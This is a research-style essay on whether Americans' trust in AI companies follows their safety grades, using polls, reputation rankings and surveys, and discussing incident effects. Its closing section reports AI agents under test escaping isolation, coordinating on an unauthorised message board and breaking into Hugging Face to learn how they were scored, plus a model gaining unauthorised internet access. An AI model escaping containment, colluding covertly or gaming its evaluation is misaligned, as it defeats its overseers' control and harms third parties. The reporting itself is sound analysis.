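Much of the agreement comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which have failing safety grades and are also the least trusted. If trust rankings were random, those two would rank lowest one time in 15. Without them, net trust has almost no relation to safety grades, and trust among people with an opinion is only weakly related to the grades. An American who followed public opinion would avoid the two worst-graded companies but get very little help choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

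Google has the opposite effect because people trust Gemini far more than Google's safety grade would suggest. Without Google, people with an opinion put the other five companies in the same order as the institute's reviewers, except that they swapped xAI and DeepSeek.

The order within the leading group means little, and treating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as equally safe raises both correlations. Among people with an opinion, the correlation rises to 0.88. Chance would produce one at least that strong exactly 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for statistical significance. But trying several versions of a calculation makes it more likely that one will reach the cutoff, so this result isn't much better evidence than the original.

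The institute weights all six domains equally, but this makes little difference to the result. Replacing the overall score with the grades from any single domain gives a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.88 among opinion-holders. The grades for Current Harms, which covers matters such as privacy and harmful answers, match the ratings no better than those for Risk Assessment, which covers tests that almost no member of the public sees. If people judged conduct by what they could see for themselves, Current Harms should match best.

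### Familiar names

The economic models predicted that if people can't see safety conduct, trust will depend more on how familiar a company is. In the March 2026 survey by Alvarez and colleagues, the share of registered voters who had heard of each company was 96% for Google, at least 92% for Meta, 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. The ranking by name recognition has a correlation of 0.90 with net trust, compared with 0.64 for the safety grades. Among people who had an opinion of the company, both correlations are 0.77.

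Part of the link between fame and net trust is automatic, because a company that few people know can't score far from zero. But the result among people with an opinion doesn't have this problem, and it means someone could predict trust just as well from fame alone as from the institute's grades.

In the survey, 1.8% of voters claimed to know an invented company. If the same share falsely claimed to know each real company, they would make up about one in 26 of the people who claimed to know Anthropic and one in eight of those who claimed to know xAI. The recognition figures are therefore fairly reliable, though less so for xAI.

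People who have an opinion of Anthropic tend to be more educated than other Americans. Voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of it than those with a high school education or less, a gap about twice as large as for xAI. College graduates also trust AI brands more. Laughlin's average net trust across the leading brands is 17.9 among graduates and 8.3 among everyone else. Some of Anthropic's 65% may therefore reflect who has heard of the company rather than what it has done.

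### Polls of people who know the company

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies each year, asking people to rate only companies they know. In 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). This 53-place gap is far clearer than any difference in Morning Consult's data, and it matches the order of the two companies' safety grades.

The Harris Poll (2026), which sells reputation tracking, first asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 which companies had the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to choose the 100 companies. Between 13 February and 3 March, a second sample of 18,523 people each rated a few companies that they were very or somewhat familiar with. Each company received about 325 ratings. People who had barely heard of Anthropic could not lower its score, which probably explains much of the difference between that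 score and its modest net trust.

Besides trust, the poll's reputation score includes character, business trajectory and, since 2026, relevance, which Axios describes as how meaningful and present a company is in today's society. The pet supply company Chewy came first. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) groups Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as brands that offer durable, reliable relationships. A company can earn that description without good safety testing, though Anthropic's well-publicised refusal to lift limits on military use of its models may have helped.

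The other companies' results broadly agree with Morning Consult's. Giles (2026), in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, received a "very good" score, while people viewed Meta and X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, less favourably. Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so we can't tell whether its reputation followed its conduct over time. OpenAI was also 68th when it first appeared in 2024.

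Knowing a company doesn't always bring people's ratings closer to those of safety reviewers. *Few People Trust AI* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,177 Americans by Caliber, another reputation-tracking firm. Meta got the lowest score for trust and liking, 61 out of 100. Anthropic scored very well among the few who knew it, but so did Mistral, which came last on the Safety Index. Cohere got the highest score, 81, though it had the weakest safety framework of the twelve that SaferAI rated. Fewer than one in ten respondents had heard of Cohere's or Mistral's AI tools, so probably no more than about 100 people rated either company. Many of them may work with these companies' products and like them for reasons unrelated to safety.

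Chatbot ratings don't show the same lead for Anthropic either. According to YouGov, which sells brand tracking, ChatGPT scored 22.4 and Claude 15.2 on general impression among people aware of each brand. Claude came first only on satisfaction, with 62.5 to ChatGPT's 55.0. In YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), Claude's net accuracy score rises from 14.4 among all users of generative AI to 24.3 among those aware of Claude, while ChatGPT scores about 32 among those aware of it. People who have heard of a chatbot may still have no view of it, and this is probably more common for Claude, so these figures probably understate its rating among people with an opinion. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's better reputation doesn't come from a general belief that Claude is the better product.

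### Changes over a year

If trust tracks conduct, companies whose grades improve should gain trust. The table compares the change in each company's safety score since the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition with the change in its net trust between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Company | Change in safety score | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | +1.4 |
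| OpenAI | −0.03 | −2.2 |
| Google | −0.07 | +6.0 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −1.5 |

The Spearman correlation between the changes in trust and the changes in safety grade is −0.03, so the two are unrelated. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, such as OpenAI's loss of 0.03 grade points. Among the larger changes, only xAI's fit the idea that trust tracks safety conduct. Meta's grade improved while it lost trust, DeepSeek's grade fell sharply while trust in it barely changed, and Gemini gained trust without any improvement in Google's grade.

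xAI's loss of trust is greater than it looks. Only 20% of Americans have an opinion of the company. If that share stayed the same over the year, a drop of 5.5 points among all adults means that net trust fell by about 27 points among opinion-holders. The same calculation for Meta AI gives a fall of only about 7 points. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation for xAI's drop, even if Morning Consult had only 700 interviews in each of the two months, the smallest sample it uses. Meta AI's drop would need about 2,100 interviews a month to be clearly more than chance.

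Meta earned its better grade partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework, which very few people will have read. xAI's troubles included Grok's sexual images of women and children, which made the news. This suggests that the public notices scandals but not safety documents, although two companies are too few to establish that.

Gemini may have gained trust in the United States and other countries because more people became familiar with it. If the share of Americans with an opinion of Gemini grew from 39% to 53% over the year, that alone could have raised its net trust among Americans from about +17 to +23.

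The two periods also match poorly. The trust figures end in April 2026, but the institute collected evidence for its July grades until 3 June. This comparison would miss any delayed public reaction to safety news. A better test would compare grades and trust at the same dates over several editions of the index.

### Who will act responsibly on AI?

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). This question is closer to safety conduct than most trust questions, which leave people free to think about usefulness, price or politics.

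TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents trusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, 30% Elon Musk, 29% Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 26% Google's Sundar Pichai and 24% Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Trust in these five tended to be lower when their companies' safety scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.4. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives, but the institute doesn't grade Microsoft.

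The question's design probably lowered the trust ratings of less famous leaders. The shares who trusted and didn't trust each leader add up to 100%, with no separate share for people who had never heard of that leader. If only 40% of respondents knew of Amodei and everyone else chose "don't trust", his 24% trust rating would mean that three in five of those who knew of him trusted him. The differences between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are also within the margin of error. The poll is therefore better evidence that young Americans distrust AI executives in general than that they rank the companies in the wrong order.

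### Musk, China and older reputations

Factors other than safety could explain several companies' trust scores. For xAI, the obvious candidate is Musk. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 Americans' spoken answers about AI between 23 March and 3 April. Their opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about Musk.

Two findings suggest that the public's view of Musk doesn't fully explain its distrust of xAI. Tesla, also a Musk company, made some of the largest gains in the Axios Harris ranking in 2026, but xAI lost more trust over the year than any other AI brand Laughlin lists. If opinions of Musk had driven both changes, the two companies' ratings should have moved in the same direction. In the CNBC poll, young people trusted Musk about as much as Altman. Musk also decides how xAI behaves, so some people who distrust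 the company because of its owner may be judging its conduct. When Slingshot told people about Grok's sexual images, many blamed Musk personally.

DeepSeek is the only Chinese company of the six, so either its nationality or its poor safety grade could explain why few people trust it. Americans in Edelman's survey were 16 points more likely to trust companies based in the United States than foreign ones. As a rough illustration, adding 16 points to DeepSeek's 50% among people with an opinion would put it just ahead of Anthropic and lower the correlation between ratings and safety grades from 0.77 to 0.14. The true adjustment could be larger or smaller, but the correlation depends heavily on why Americans distrust one company. A poll that included Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have better grades than DeepSeek, would be a fairer test.

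Google, Meta and Microsoft had reputations long before they released chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot is almost as trusted as Gemini, with a net score of +21, and 70% of people with an opinion of it trust it. Laughlin also found that Meta AI was the only brand that most people who don't use AI had an opinion about. They can't be judging Meta's chatbot from experience, so they are probably thinking of Facebook and Instagram.

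Earlier reputation scores fit this explanation. In Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), Google and Microsoft scored in the 70s, OpenAI 71.8, Meta 59.6 and X 58.8. Two years later, people with an opinion still trusted Meta AI and xAI less than Gemini, Copilot and OpenAI. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) attributed this distrust to the public's disenchantment with social media.

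An old reputation can still be evidence of a company's conduct. Someone who thinks Meta handled private data carelessly on Facebook has some reason to expect the same from its AI. But such a judgement changes slowly, which may explain why Meta got no credit for its improved grade. It also covers only failings that the two businesses share, so it would help little in predicting whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

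Slingshot's interviews contain some evidence that people think about companies' conduct. Respondents with strong feelings about particular companies talked mainly about aspects of conduct that make headlines, namely ethics, privacy, surveillance and whether companies put profit before the public good. Several praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses, while xAI and the data company Palantir drew the most criticism.

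### Products with different names from their makers

Morning Consult asked about two products, Gemini and Meta AI, and three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. People may judge a familiar product more kindly than the company behind it. In the United States, ChatGPT has a net trust of +18, compared with +9 for OpenAI.

Correcting for this would probably not change the order at the top. If ChatGPT's score replaced OpenAI's, OpenAI would still come second. If Google scored 9 points lower than Gemini, the same gap as between OpenAI and ChatGPT, it would still come first with +14. Either change would leave the correlation at 0.64. But the correction would greatly shrink Google's apparent lead in trust over OpenAI, since Gemini scores 14 points above OpenAI but only 5 above ChatGPT.

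The uncertainty is greatest for xAI. Verasight's survey found that 51% of adults recognised "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". That is more than three times the share of voters who recognised the name xAI alone. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* put awareness of Grok at about 38%, almost the same as Claude's 39%. Some people who gave Morning Consult an opinion of xAI may have been rating X, the social network. xAI has since become SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), so a poll that uses the new name may also measure opinions of Musk's rocket company. Asking about both the chatbot and its maker, as Morning Consult already does for ChatGPT and OpenAI, would show how much each company's score depends on the name used in the question.

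## Surveys of individuals: who trusts AI companies

Six companies are too few to separate the effect of safety on trust from that of fame, nationality or a well-known owner. Surveys of individuals have thousands of respondents, so researchers can examine which traits and beliefs correlate with trust. If trust tracks safety conduct, knowledge of that conduct should correlate with trust.

### A model of trust from 47 countries

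*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, online between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne researchers received part of their funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

Respondents rated their confidence in several kinds of institution to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 84% in emerging economies. The shares with high confidence were 30% and 55%. People in both groups of countries had less confidence in their governments than in these companies. The category of big technology companies included Apple and Huawei as well as OpenAI and Meta.

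Gillespie and colleagues then used four sets of beliefs and experiences to predict how far each person trusts AI systems.

| Predictor | What it combines | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current laws and rules make AI safe, and confidence in companies, government, universities and hospitals | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | How far people expect AI to bring a range of benefits | 0.23 |
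| AI literacy | Knowledge of AI, confidence in using it, and training | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | How much people worry about a range of risks | −0.08 |

The coefficients appear to be standardised. If so, someone one standard deviation above average on the first measure and average on the other three would be 0.62 standard deviations above average in trust. The model accounts for 79% of the differences in trust between people. The coefficient for risks is so small that people who worry a lot about AI seem to trust it almost as much as otherwise similar people who don't.

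The model predicts trust in AI systems, and confidence in companies is only one part of one predictor. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a paper on Denmark and Romania, notes that the 0.62 reflects confidence in how institutions govern AI rather than trust in institutions generally. The predictor also overlaps with the outcome, because one of the statements used to measure trust is that AI applications "are safe and secure to use", and someone who thinks laws and companies keep AI safe will naturally agree with it.

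People's belief that AI laws are adequate probably has little to do with the laws themselves. About two in five people thought their country's rules for AI were adequate, but most people didn't know of any law or policy that applied to AI. Those who thought the rules were adequate may have been expressing a general sense that someone is in charge. The literacy measure doesn't cover companies' conduct either. Its only factual questions were whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI, and a person could answer all three correctly without knowing that safety frameworks exist.

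### Income, age and party in the United States

Americans' views of AI companies differ more by income than by any other trait that Morning Consult reports. Laughlin reports that in its May 2026 survey of 1,048 adults, AI companies had a net score for using AI responsibly of +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. Average net trust in the leading AI brands, which comes from a different question, also varies most by income.

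| Trait | Most trusting group | Least trusting group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $100,000 or more, +23.7 | Under $50,000, +7.8 | 15.9 |
| Generation | Millennials, +17.7 | Gen Z, +4.1 | 13.6 |
| Party | Republicans, +18.8 | Independents, +5.9 | 12.9 |
| Place | Urban, +17.9 | Rural, +6.8 | 11.1 |
| Education | College graduates, +17.9 | Everyone else, +8.3 | 9.6 |
| Sex | Men, +15.6 | Women, +8.7 | 6.9 |

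As with the gaps between countries, differences in companies' conduct can't explain much of the gap in trust between high and low earners. High earners might know more about that conduct, but other differences seem more important. In the 47-country study, 70% of high earners had some training in AI, compared with 18% of low earners, and more of them expected benefits from it. They were also far more likely to consider existing regulation sufficient (69% to 28%), although rich and poor people in the same country live under the same laws.

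Young Americans' distrust is partly a distrust of brands in general. Laughlin notes that Gen Z (people now in their teens and twenties) gives lower scores to consumer brands of all kinds. In many other countries, young people trust AI more than older people do. In Germany, ChatGPT's net trust is +29.6 among people aged 18 to 29 and +8.3 among those over 65, compared with +12.9 and +10.3 in the United States.

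The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' trust in AI brands has widened, mostly because Democrats lost trust. Democrats' average net trust fell from a peak above +12 in October 2025 to +7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near +18, so the gap grew from roughly 6 points to about 11. Its exact size is uncertain because another of Laughlin's charts shows Democrats at +10.9 for March and April together, which would make the gap 8 points.

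The change is clearest for OpenAI. Axios reports that the company's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans and Democrats may have heard different news about OpenAI or cared about different parts of its conduct, but political loyalty is a simpler explanation. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. Anthropic, which angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, has a partisan gap of only 1 point.

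The parties also differ in their views of the technology itself. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found in early October that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans as a whole, who were split 46% to 45%.

### Trusting companies to decide AI's future

One of the lowest figures for trust comes from a YouGov survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company. Of the 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over surveyed in November and December 2025, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest share for any institution in the survey, below state and local government (19%), the federal government and international bodies (20% each), and independent experts (43%).

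Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI companies, and it presents its own policy proposals alongside the results. But it would have little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of its industry. The sample is large, with a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between companies and government.

Anthropic's 15% figure is compatible with Morning Consult's finding that 32% of adults trust OpenAI, because Anthropic asked specifically about authority over AI's future. The remaining 85% includes people who answered "don't know", so it is not the share who distrust the companies.

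People seem more willing to listen to outsiders than to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, and their answers included university and nonprofit researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Six of the seven reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index are academics, so the public might give its grades some weight if more people heard about them.

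People who trust AI companies don't necessarily oppose regulating AI. In a 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, Americans who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. But Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation.

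The difference may lie in what each survey asked people to support. Anthropic's survey found both patterns among the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than others did and were much less inclined to slow or stop development, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed. Trust in companies may reduce support for slowing or stopping AI without reducing support for rules.

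### Does knowledge go with trust?

Many people say they know too little to judge. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% of US adults said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model is safe, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. On the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 33% said they lacked the information to judge, 43% thought the proposals mainly benefited the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

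Researchers have usually measured knowledge of AI in general, and its link with trust is weak or inconsistent. In the 47-country model, people with higher AI literacy trusted AI systems slightly more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* reports that in Denmark, one index of AI literacy rose to 0.56 by late 2025 while the matching index of trust stayed at 0.41. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites one study in which people with more computer knowledge considered algorithms fairer, and another in which they worried more about privacy. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about particular risks.

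No published survey seems to have tested what people know about AI companies' safety practices and compared the results with their trust in each company. Studies of general knowledge can't substitute for such a survey, because they measure whether knowledge raises trust overall. If knowledge helps people distinguish between companies, it should raise trust in some and lower it in others. Suppose well-informed people trust Anthropic 10 points more than others do and xAI 10 points less. A survey that averaged the two companies would find no connection between knowledge and trust, even though well-informed people's trust followed the companies' conduct much more closely.

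A better survey might check whether people know which companies have published a safety framework, which have weakened a promise to pause, and which allow outsiders to test a model before release. It would also measure how far the same people trust each company. If those who knew more showed a larger gap in trust between companies with good and bad grades, the result would support the economic models' prediction about people who follow the industry closely. It still wouldn't prove that knowledge had changed their minds, since people who already admired Anthropic might read more about its safety work.

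### Use and trust

People who use AI more also tend to trust it and its makers more. In the 47-country study, confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI correlated with use at .40. Americans who don't use AI are less likely to have any view of its makers. Laughlin found that for a typical AI brand, the share with no opinion is about 20 points higher among non-users.

Using a chatbot could make people trust its maker, or people could avoid products from companies they distrust. Disappointed users may also have quit, leaving the satisfied ones. Something else could also produce the correlation between use and trust, even if neither affected the other.

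Income could create a link between AI use and trust even if using AI doesn't affect trust. Suppose 80 of 100 high earners use AI, compared with 40 of 100 low earners. Suppose also that 60% of high earners and 30% of low earners trust AI companies, whether or not they use AI.

| Group | Users | Users who trust | Non-users | Non-users who trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
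| Low earners | 40 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 30 (37.5%) |

In the example, users are 12.5 percentage points more likely than non-users to trust the companies, even though using AI doesn't affect anyone's trust. The gap arises because most users are high earners and most non-users are low earners. A researcher could remove it by comparing people with similar incomes, but differences the survey didn't measure, such as whether a person's job rewards them for using AI, could still distort the comparison.

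Gillespie and colleagues call their predictors "drivers" of trust but acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. They surveyed each person only once. They can show that confidence in institutions and trust in AI go together, but a model in which trust in AI raises confidence in institutions might fit the same answers about equally well. Surveying the same people over several years would help, because researchers could then see which changed first.

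People also use AI without trusting it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but average trust in AI brands fell during the last six months of that period.

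At work, trust may affect how people use AI more than how often they use it. Gillespie and colleagues modelled employees' behaviour separately and found that trust added very little to the prediction of how often they used AI (coefficient 0.05, compared with 0.46 for literacy). Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to engage with it critically, which includes checking its output for errors (coefficient −0.24 for trust). Similarly, users in Bashir and colleagues' model show trust by checking less often.

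### The reasons people give

Few Americans choose safety conduct as something they like about AI companies. Morning Consult showed respondents lists of positive and negative statements about the companies and asked which they agreed with. The most popular positive statement, chosen by 31%, was that the companies make information easier to access. The table pairs three positive statements about honesty and good intentions with similar negative ones.

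| Positive statement | Agree | Negative statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront about limitations and risks | 13% | Dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns | 33% |
| Sincerely interested in limiting harm | 13% | Put profit before the public good | 31% |
| Leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% | Run by people who are not trustworthy | 28% |

Only 13% agreed that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, people see little benevolence or integrity in AI companies. They see somewhat more ability, since 24% called the companies innovative and their technology impressive.

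Many people probably have no firm view on these points. At least 60% agreed with neither statement about the companies' leaders, and at least 54% agreed with neither statement about openness. Someone who didn't choose "upfront about limitations" may think the companies are secretive, or may never have considered the question.

Open-ended questions get less predictable answers. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. About 32% raised the companies' responsibility or trustworthiness, mostly in negative terms. One woman said she did "not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". But 63% talked about everyday uses of AI, one of only two themes with a clearly positive tone. The participants had chosen to talk to an AI about AI, so they don't represent the country.

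Surveys differ on whether transparency would make people trust companies more. In Caliber's *What Companies Need to Know About AI’s Trust Problem*, 25% agreed that they were more likely to trust a company that was transparent about how it uses AI, and 31% disagreed. Caliber interprets the 31% as people whose trust isn't affected by transparency, though some of them may trust such a company less. People aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical, with 19% agreeing and 36% disagreeing.

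Gillespie and colleagues got a much more favourable response when they asked about specific safeguards. On average, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if measures such as monitoring and human oversight were in place. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%. Neither survey asked about frontier developers in particular. Caliber's statement applies to any company that uses AI, and Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI systems. The safeguards may also have appealed more because they are meant to prevent harm, whereas a transparent company may only be admitting to it. This would fit O'Neill's argument that disclosure is of little use to people who can't check what it means.

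People may also be wrong about why they trust or distrust a company. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job may therefore agree that the companies put profit first, and someone who loves ChatGPT may conclude that OpenAI must be sincere about safety. In both cases the feeling came first and the person used the reason to justify it, but a survey would record the reason as the cause. Poortinga and Pidgeon's research on genetically modified food makes this plausible, because people with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit those views.

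Even a sincere reason for distrust may not help people distinguish between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all need to make money, so someone who distrusts AI companies because of the profit motive has a reason to distrust all three. To trust one more than another, that person would need to know which had given up revenue for safety.

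## Repeated polls around safety failures

Repeated polls can show whether people lost trust in a company before or after a failure, which a one-time survey can't. If trust in the company falls soon after an incident while trust in other companies stays about the same, the incident is the most likely cause.

### Before and after an incident

In the basic design, pollsters ask the same question before and after an incident, about both the company at fault and companies that had nothing to do with it. The change in answers about the uninvolved companies shows how answers about the company at fault would probably have changed without the incident. In this made-up example, an AI company has an incident between two polls.

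| Company | Net trust before | Net trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company at fault | +9 | −3 | −12 |
| Rival AI company | +8 | +1 | −7 |
| Supermarket chain | +30 | +29 | −1 |

The supermarket chain's one-point loss suggests that something else, such as bad economic news, slightly lowered trust in every company. Subtracting that point leaves a loss of 11 points for the company at fault and 6 for its rival, so the spillover ratio is a little over one half. Because the incident also lowered trust in the rival, a researcher who used the rival as the comparison would underestimate the company's loss at 5 points. The comparison companies therefore need to come from outside the AI industry.

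To measure a change in opinion, repeated polls also have to keep the question and answer options the same. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys and found that people's answers depended a lot on the options they were offered. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In May, only 39% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let people answer that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that. Treating these two polls as a trend would make it look as if the share who see more harm than good had fallen by 16 points in two months.

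Publication dates can be misleading too. Pew Research Center published a survey on 16 September 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Roser lists the interview dates as 22 to 28 June, so the responses can't be a reaction to safety news from later that summer.

### How large a change polls can detect

Two polls of different people will give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. If a share p of people give a certain answer in two polls of n people each, the margin of error for the change is

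1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people in each poll and a share near 50%, the margin of error on the change between two polls is 4.4 points. Chance alone would produce a bigger change only 5% of the time. If an incident lowers trust in a company by 3 points, pollsters comparing two ordinary polls will usually miss it. They would miss a true fall of 4.4 points about half the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 6.3 points.

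Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, makes poll results even less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 Americans, reports a design effect of 1.67, meaning that weighting raised the variance of its results by 67%. The same weighting would raise the 4.4-point margin to 5.7 points.

Net trust is even noisier, because someone who switches from trusting to distrusting a company counts twice in the score. At OpenAI's level of 32% trust and 23% distrust, the margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people is 6.5 points, or 8.3 with Annenberg's weighting. Subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's would raise the margin to about 10 points if different people rated each company.

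Pollsters can detect smaller changes in opinion by surveying more people. Detecting a 2-point change in a share near 50% takes about 4,800 people in each poll, and more if the results are weighted. Pollsters can also interview the same people twice, as Annenberg did with 1,241 of its respondents. If people's two answers correlate at .6, the margin of error on the change for 1,000 people falls from 4.4 points to 2.8, because random differences between two separate samples no longer add to the error.

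### The lawsuits over young users

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

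Morning Consult tracks both Character.AI and OpenAI, but its published figures start in January 2025, after the first Character.AI suit. They do cover the first suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. According to Laughlin, average net trust in ten leading AI brands kept rising after that suit and peaked two months later, in October. That average could hide a fall in OpenAI's own score, because a 10-point loss for one brand lowers the average by only one point.

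In the year to April 2026, net trust fell by 2.5 points for Character.AI, by 2.2 for OpenAI, and by an average of 1.2 for the other eight brands. That difference of about one point is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Many people may not have connected the deaths with Character.AI. In spring 2026, 64% of Americans had no opinion of the company. Among those who had one, 58% trusted it, the same share as for OpenAI. That is surprisingly high for a company whose best-known news stories are about children's deaths. People who use AI are more likely to have an opinion of AI brands, so many of these respondents may have been satisfied customers.

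People seem aware of the general problem. In Laughlin's May 2026 survey, 31% agreed that people are developing unhealthy relationships with AI companies' products, and more respondents expected AI to harm children and young people over the next five years than expected it to help them. These questions asked about AI companies in general, so the answers don't show whether respondents blamed the companies that families had sued. Parents of teenagers would be a better group to study, since they have the most reason to follow the lawsuits. If their trust in Character.AI and OpenAI fell more than other adults' did, while their trust in Gemini did not, the lawsuits would be a likely cause.

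### Grok's sexualised images

Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced and publicly shared about 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent. About 23,000 of them probably showed minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. xAI imposed restrictions only after a public outcry.

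The scandal is a strong test of whether the public punishes a single AI company for its safety conduct, because it was unusually easy to understand and to blame on one company. Anyone on X, where Grok posts its replies, could see the images, and politicians soon named the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the content "absolutely appalling" and that the country's communications regulator contacted X and xAI to ask what they were doing about it. A growing number of other countries also demanded action.

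Morning Consult's figures are consistent with that. xAI lost 5.5 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, while the other nine brands lost an average of about 1 point. That is a large difference for a company that only a fifth of Americans have an opinion about. But the same year includes July 2025, when Grok caused another scandal by posting antisemitic messages. Monthly scores would show whether trust fell in January, but Laughlin doesn't give them for xAI.

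In Britain, YouGov measured general impressions of AI brands in July 2026. Grok scored −22.4, compared with an average of −1.2, and YouGov concluded that bad headlines had damaged its reputation. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that Grok's score fell. Grok may have been just as unpopular in December, partly because of its owner, Elon Musk. When YouGov polled Britons during the scandal, it reported that Musk "continues to be very unpopular", which implies that his unpopularity predated the scandal.

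YouGov's American tracker can't provide a baseline either, because it began following AI brands daily in mid-January, just after the images had spread (YouGov, 2026). Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) compared January with May and found that more people had heard of Grok by May, but that engagement among people with high incomes had fallen by 7 percentage points. January is a poor starting point for judging the scandal's effect, since some people may already have reacted by then.

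### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious safety failure of 2026 was harder for the public to picture. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

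*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that neither company knew about the break-in at first. The story reached national television. On 2 August, CBS News published *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". None of the published polls seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the attack.

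OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The second pause followed a separate incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

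These pauses make the polls harder to interpret. Some people might trust OpenAI more because it gave up valuable time to fix a problem, while others might trust it less because the problem was serious enough to stop work. These reactions could cancel out in an average. A pollster could separate them by asking about OpenAI after the break-in and again after each pause.

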